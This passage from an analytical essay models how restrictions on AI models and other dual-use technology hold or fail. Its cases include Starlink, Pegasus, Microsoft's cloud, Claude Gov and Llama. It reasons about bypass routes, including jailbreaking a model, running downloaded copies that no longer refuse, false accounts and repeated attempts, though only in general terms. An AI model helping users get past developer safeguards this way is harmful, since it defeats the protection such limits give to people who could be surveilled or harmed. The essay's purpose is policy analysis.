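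Rights groups welcomed the decision, but Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and others asked Microsoft to go further and suspend all business that contributes to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies. The EFF, an American digital rights group, called the decision a positive step. It said that Google had given no substantive answer to its letter asking about the company's own human rights promises, and that Amazon had not acknowledged a similar letter. If the unit chose Amazon's cloud next, Microsoft's terms would not have applied there.

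### What an off switch needs in order to work

Like NSO with its kill switch, SpaceX and Microsoft could stop only the misuse they knew about. Both had complete technical control over their services but needed outsiders to identify who was misusing them. Russian forces had used Starlink for at least two years before Ukraine supplied a list of legitimate terminals, and Microsoft relied on journalists' account of what was on its servers.

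A cut-off also works only if the user can't easily replace what it takes away. A customer can copy recordings over the internet to any other large cloud company, but satellite networks take years to build. In mid-2025 the closest competitor, Europe's OneWeb, had about 650 satellites in low orbit, less than a tenth of SpaceX's number. A Russian unit that lost Starlink in February 2026 therefore had to manage with older equipment.

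Even then, the advantage is temporary. Within weeks of the cut-off, Kolomychenko (2026) argued that Russia could replace Starlink. *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off* (Katola, 2026) reports that Russia is building its own satellite network, Rassvet, and that Ukraine has named 49 Russian and Belarusian companies behind it. Ukraine began looking for substitutes too. Two days after the October slowdown started, *Restrictions on Starlink* (Militarnyi, 2026) discussed alternatives for Ukraine's drones. Each time a provider cuts or restricts service, it gives all its customers, including friendly ones, a reason to depend on it less.

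### Whether a company should have this power

Many politicians object to leaving such decisions to a company. Martha Lane Fox, a member of Britain's House of Lords, complained that Musk alone controls Starlink, so access to a vital service depends on "his whims". An executive is not accountable to voters and need not explain a decision that may cost soldiers their lives. In October 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren warned of an "enormous risk" to the United States if Musk had slowed Ukraine's service (Carter, 2026, *Warren warns of 'enormous risk' to US if Musk throttled Starshield*).

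Governments have had the same worry about services they rely on. During a quarrel with Trump in 2025, Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts, and NASA lawyers felt they had to consider whether the threat counted as notice to end a contract. He withdrew it. Lori Garver, a former deputy head of the agency, wants contracts to guarantee that he can't cut off the government.

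Smith replied that Microsoft "is not a government or a country" and, like any company, decides what to offer its customers. This argument is persuasive in the case of mass surveillance, because Microsoft had published its rule in advance and disabled particular services after a review. A law requiring Microsoft to keep storing the recordings would have made it take part in something its own terms forbid. The argument is weaker for Kherson, where SpaceX reportedly acted without warning, and where soldiers could not find another supplier during a battle.

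A government can also use this power arbitrarily, as Ukraine discovered in October. A government has a better claim than a company to make decisions about war, but only if someone is willing to take responsibility for them. Because both a company and a government were involved, each could say the other was responsible.

Buyers can protect themselves by using several suppliers. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said that in wartime "you want duplicated systems", even though they cost more. This approach helps rich countries most, and it protects abusive customers as well as threatened ones.

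It would also help if the contract listed the uses that justify a cut-off, named who may order one, and required written reasons. Notice is harder to arrange, because a drone pilot needs to know about a restriction before takeoff, while a surveillance unit warned in advance can copy its files. The contract could therefore let the supplier suspend service immediately for a few listed abuses, while preserving the evidence, and require notice before any other restriction on a service that troops are using in combat.

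## How vetoes, bypasses and substitutes combine

A customer who wants to use a model in a way its developer forbids needs only one route past the restriction. The restriction may therefore fail more often than it holds, even if each route is unlikely to work. In the 1970s, two political scientists used simple probability to explain why government programmes fail, and the same calculation applies to restrictions.

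### Seventy agreements

In the 1960s the US Economic Development Administration agreed to fund an aircraft hangar and a terminal in Oakland, California, to create permanent jobs for minority groups. O’Toole (2011), in *The EDA in Oakland*, describes a project with money, local support and little apparent conflict, but after several years it had achieved almost nothing.

In *Implementation* (1984, first published in 1973), Pressman and Wildavsky blamed the number of approvals such projects need. If a programme needs 70 independent agreements, each 99% likely, the chance of getting them all is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. If each is 95% likely, the chance falls to just under 3%.

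The same calculation applies to a model release that several actors can veto. If the developer's board, its main investor, its cloud partner and two government agencies must all agree, and each agrees 90% of the time, the release goes ahead only 59% of the time. These percentages and those in the examples that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

Agreements also "had to be maintained after they were reached", according to a remark O'Toole quotes from the book. Anthropic had been selling Fable 5 for three days when the Commerce Department's export order arrived.

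### Every route has to stay closed

Suppose a police force wants to track a woman with a model whose developer forbids it. The force might get a minister to press the developer, borrow another firm's account, buy through a cloud company with looser terms, trick the model into answering, or run a downloaded copy that no longer refuses. Let b be the chance that a particular route opens within a year. If the routes are independent, the chance that the restriction holds is:

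P(holds) = (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂) … (1 − bₙ)

If five independent routes each have a 10% chance per year of defeating a restriction, the restriction has a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth power) of surviving the first year. If those annual chances stay the same, it has a 35% chance of surviving two years and a 21% chance of surviving three.

The result matches the one for the release because the developer, like the Oakland officials, now needs many things to go right. Involving another company can therefore make improper requests more or less likely to succeed. Suppose two cloud companies each independently refuse 90% of improper requests from the police. Those requests fail 99% of the time if both companies must agree, but only 81% of the time if either company's agreement is enough.

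Some routes are usually much weaker than others. If the minister's pressure works 60% of the time, the restriction is more likely to fail than to hold, and the developer's choice of what to fix matters a great deal:

| Illustrative assumptions | Chance that the restriction holds |
|---|---|
| All five routes at 10% | 59% |
| Minister's route at 60%, four others at 10% | 26% |
| Minister's route halved to 30%, four others at 10% | 46% |
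| Minister's route at 60%, one of the others closed | 29% |
| Minister's route at 60%, all four others closed | 40% |

Halving the minister's chance of success helps more than closing all four other routes. A restriction fails at least as often as its weakest route succeeds, so this developer's restriction would usually fail even with perfect identity checks. The developer may improve the checks anyway, because it knows how to do that and may have no way to make a minister less persuasive.

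### When another supplier will do

Substitution further lowers the chance that the restriction prevents the use. Suppose a refused user finds an equally good supplier 80% of the time. The restriction then prevents the use only if it holds and the user finds no substitute, which happens about 12% of the time (59% × 20%).

Even a perfect restriction would prevent the use only 20% of the time. If the developer instead kept its current restriction but persuaded enough competitors to refuse the same use, cutting the chance of finding a substitute to 40%, it would prevent the use 35% of the time. When several companies sell similar models, a developer may therefore achieve more by getting competitors to adopt its rule than by enforcing the rule better itself.

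A user can have a good chance of finding a substitute even if most suppliers are reluctant. If eight other suppliers each have an independent 20% chance of agreeing, there is an 83% chance that at least one will. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies to provide AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use". DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some of these companies mainly sell chips or computing, so the Pentagon did not gain eight equivalents of Claude, but one good substitute might have been enough.

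This calculation leaves out delay. The Pentagon took about seven months to move most of its classified AI work away from Anthropic. A wait like that might ruin a military operation but barely affect a police force building a database over several years. Some developers also refuse because they don't want to take part in a harmful use, and refusing keeps them out of it even if a competitor agrees the next day.

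### Second tries and package deals

Complicated programmes succeed more often than Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic implies, and in 1982 Elinor Bowen offered several reasons why. An official who is refused can ask again, combine several approvals into one package, ask for less, or use early agreements to win over people who are undecided. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander, 1989) explains that Bowen relaxed the assumption that each agreement is independent of the others.

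Asking again greatly raises a programme's chance of success. If a programme needs 70 agreements and each is 90% likely, it succeeds less than 0.1% of the time. If officials can ask anyone who refuses one more time, with the same 90% chance of agreement, each agreement becomes 99% likely and the programme's chance rises to 49%.

Users are more likely to get past a restriction if they keep trying. A route with a 10% chance of working on one try has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten. If the police try each of the five routes ten times, the restriction has only about a 0.5% chance of holding.

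These figures assume that every try has the same chance of success, which is often wrong. A supplier may learn from failed attempts and improve its defences. If each try is half as likely to succeed as the one before, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 19% instead of 65%. The supplier needs runtime control to improve its defences this way. Anthropic could improve Fable 5's filters after a jailbreak, but Meta could not do the same for downloaded copies of Llama, so users could keep trying new methods and share the ones that worked.

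Combining approvals can help as much as asking again. If officials group 70 agreements into seven packages, each with a 99% chance of approval, the programme has a 93% chance of success. Anthropic benefited from such a package. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the company and the General Services Administration announced an agreement in August 2025 to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches of the federal government.

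The "all lawful uses" clause is also a package, because a developer that signs it permits every lawful use it had forbidden, instead of approving each one separately. But people may be less willing to approve a package than a single request. Anthropic, for example, refused the clause because of just two of the restrictions it would have removed.

Alexander's criticism goes further than Bowen's. He found no empirical basis for the probabilities in the model and concluded that it fits only one special case of how organisations carry out programmes. Both objections apply to the formula for restrictions. If each of the five routes has a 5% chance of opening, the restriction holds 77% of the time, but at 20% it holds only 33% of the time. No developer knows its figures well enough to say which result applies. The formula is more useful for comparing remedies, because closing the route most likely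 to open improves the restriction's chance of holding the most, whatever the exact numbers are.

### One actor pressing at several points

The 59% estimate assumes that the five routes open independently. If we know only that each route has a 10% chance of opening, the restriction could hold anywhere from 50% of the time, if no two routes ever open together, to 90% of the time, if all five always open together.

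Powerful users tend to have several ways around a restriction at once. A ministry can threaten a developer's contracts, pressure its cloud partner and hire engineers to alter a downloaded model. The same few executives may also make several of the decisions about whether to allow an exception, with the same lost revenue in mind each time. After allowing one, they may find it harder to justify refusing the next.

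This can make a restriction look better than it is. Suppose one user in ten is powerful and can open each route 55% of the time, while everyone else can open each route 5% of the time. The average for each route is still 10%, but the restriction holds 70% of the time overall, compared with 59% if the routes were independent. It holds 77% of the time against ordinary users and only 2% of the time against powerful ones. A developer that looked only at the overall rate could miss that the restriction barely affects the users who can do the most harm.

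The US government pressed Anthropic in several ways at once. For example, it issued supply chain designations under two laws, and needed only one to survive in court to keep Anthropic out of military contracts. If each had an independent 50% chance of surviving, there would be a 75% chance that at least one did. But both cases arose from the same events, so using the second law probably raised the government's odds by less than 25 percentage points.

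Shared causes of failure do more damage when several safeguards protect the same route. Suppose a user must get past a model's training, a live filter and an account check, and each fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail only 0.1% of the time. But if one official tries to have all three waived and succeeds 10% of the time, people get past all three safeguards about a hundred times as often.

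A handover can remove several safeguards at once without any pressure, as it did with Claude Gov. Before a sale, a developer should therefore check how many of its safeguards would still work afterwards.

Dependence between organisations can also make a restriction stronger. Alexander suggests that programmes may need such dependence to succeed. The formula would count Ukraine and SpaceX as two possible points of failure in blocking smuggled Starlink terminals, although neither could have blocked them effectively alone.

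### Whose agreement is necessary

Counting the people who can refuse also leaves out how much their preferences differ. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, studies governments by asking which people and groups have to agree before a policy can change. He calls them veto players. Change generally becomes harder as their number grows and as their preferences move further apart. For example, after European governments gave up unanimity for many decisions in the late 1980s, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within about five years.

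An earlier article, *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), adds that a group whose members agree is harder to move from its position than a divided one. The US government was divided over Mythos Preview, so Anthropic could work with the agencies that wanted the model.

A veto adds no further constraint if its holder would accept any change that the other veto players accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed", which happens when the player's preferences lie between those of the others. A French president, for instance, matters as a separate veto player mainly when an opposing party controls parliament.

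NSO's power to refuse a Pegasus customer therefore adds protection only if NSO would refuse a sale that Israel's government allows. NSO says it rejects some customers, but it does not publish enough for outsiders to know whether Israel would have allowed those sales. In the reported Saudi case, NSO asked only for the right paperwork, so its veto added almost no protection.

The same reasoning applies to agencies within a government. The Commerce Department issued its June order on Anthropic's models without an interagency review. If four departments had needed to agree, each with an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the order would have had a 41% chance of going ahead. But if all four answered to a president who wanted the order, they might have counted as little more than one veto player.

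Veto players protect the status quo. Before a release, nobody outside the company has the model, so each additional veto helps keep it restricted. After a handover, the user has it, and the developer may need the user's consent to change anything. Canada with CIRUS and Anthropic with Claude Gov both began as veto players and ended up needing the customer's permission.

Tsebelis also describes something very like a bypass. When President François Mitterrand refused to sign the French government's ordinances, the government's majority introduced the same measures as bills in parliament, where he had no veto. A customer who goes to a second cloud company after the first refuses does much the same.

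Veto-player theory is less useful for explaining thefts, leaks and smuggling. Whoever posted the LLaMA weights on 4chan, for example, did not need anyone's agreement. The theory also treats each player's preferences as fixed, but a powerful government can pressure other players to change their minds, as the United States did over the nuclear exemption for India.

### The eight cases side by side

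The table compares the eight cases by who could refuse, who could overrule or avoid the refusal, and what the supplier could still see and stop.

| Case | Who could refuse | Who could overrule or avoid the refusal | What the supplier could see | What it could still stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Department of War | Anthropic, by contract | The Department, by using its copy unseen or changing supplier | Almost nothing | Delivery of later models |
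| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic and the Commerce Department | Commerce, which overrode Anthropic's decision to sell | Much of the use, but not users' nationality | Everyone's access |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic and, informally, the White House | Outsiders who reportedly got in through a vendor | Requests, but not always who sent them | Any access it knew about |
| Models sold through clouds and resellers | The developer or seller, for its own customers | Customers who used another seller or false accounts | Part of the traffic | Known accounts, until users opened new ones |
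| Llama | Meta, before the first download | Anyone with a copy | Mainly what users made public | Future releases and some hosted copies |
| India's CIRUS reactor | Canada and the United States, before delivery | India, by calling its explosion peaceful | What India disclosed or let visitors see | Further aid and supplies |
| Pegasus | NSO and Israel's Defense Ministry | Israel's prime minister, reportedly, and customers who misused it unseen | Logs, with the customer's permission | A customer's whole system |
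| Starlink and Microsoft's cloud | SpaceX, Microsoft and, for Starshield, the US government | Smugglers, and a unit that apparently moved its data | Terminals' location and speed, or billing records | Service, but not the use of copied data |

The missing probabilities cannot be estimated from these cases, which became public largely because someone fought over a restriction or got past it. A police force that accepted a refusal and gave up would probably leave no record. O'Toole criticises Pressman and Wildavsky for telling a gripping story and then fitting a theory to it, and drawing general rules from eight prominent disputes carries the same risk.

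With Claude Gov, Llama and CIRUS, the supplier lost most of its view of how the product was used and its power to stop that use at the same time. In the other cases, the supplier kept some way to shut the product off but never had a complete view of who was using it and why.

Governments made all the successful overrides. Bypasses needed much less power, and the people responsible included members of an online forum and smugglers as well as large companies and armies. Better account checks can make bypasses harder for many of these people, but they won't protect a developer from a government that can change what the developer is allowed to sell.

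Governments were also among those who refused, and in the Saudi case one government reportedly refused and then overruled its own refusal. Requiring a government's approval adds a veto, but it also gives that government more power over the supplier's other decisions. The protection this veto provides depends on whether anyone can stop the government from changing its mind.
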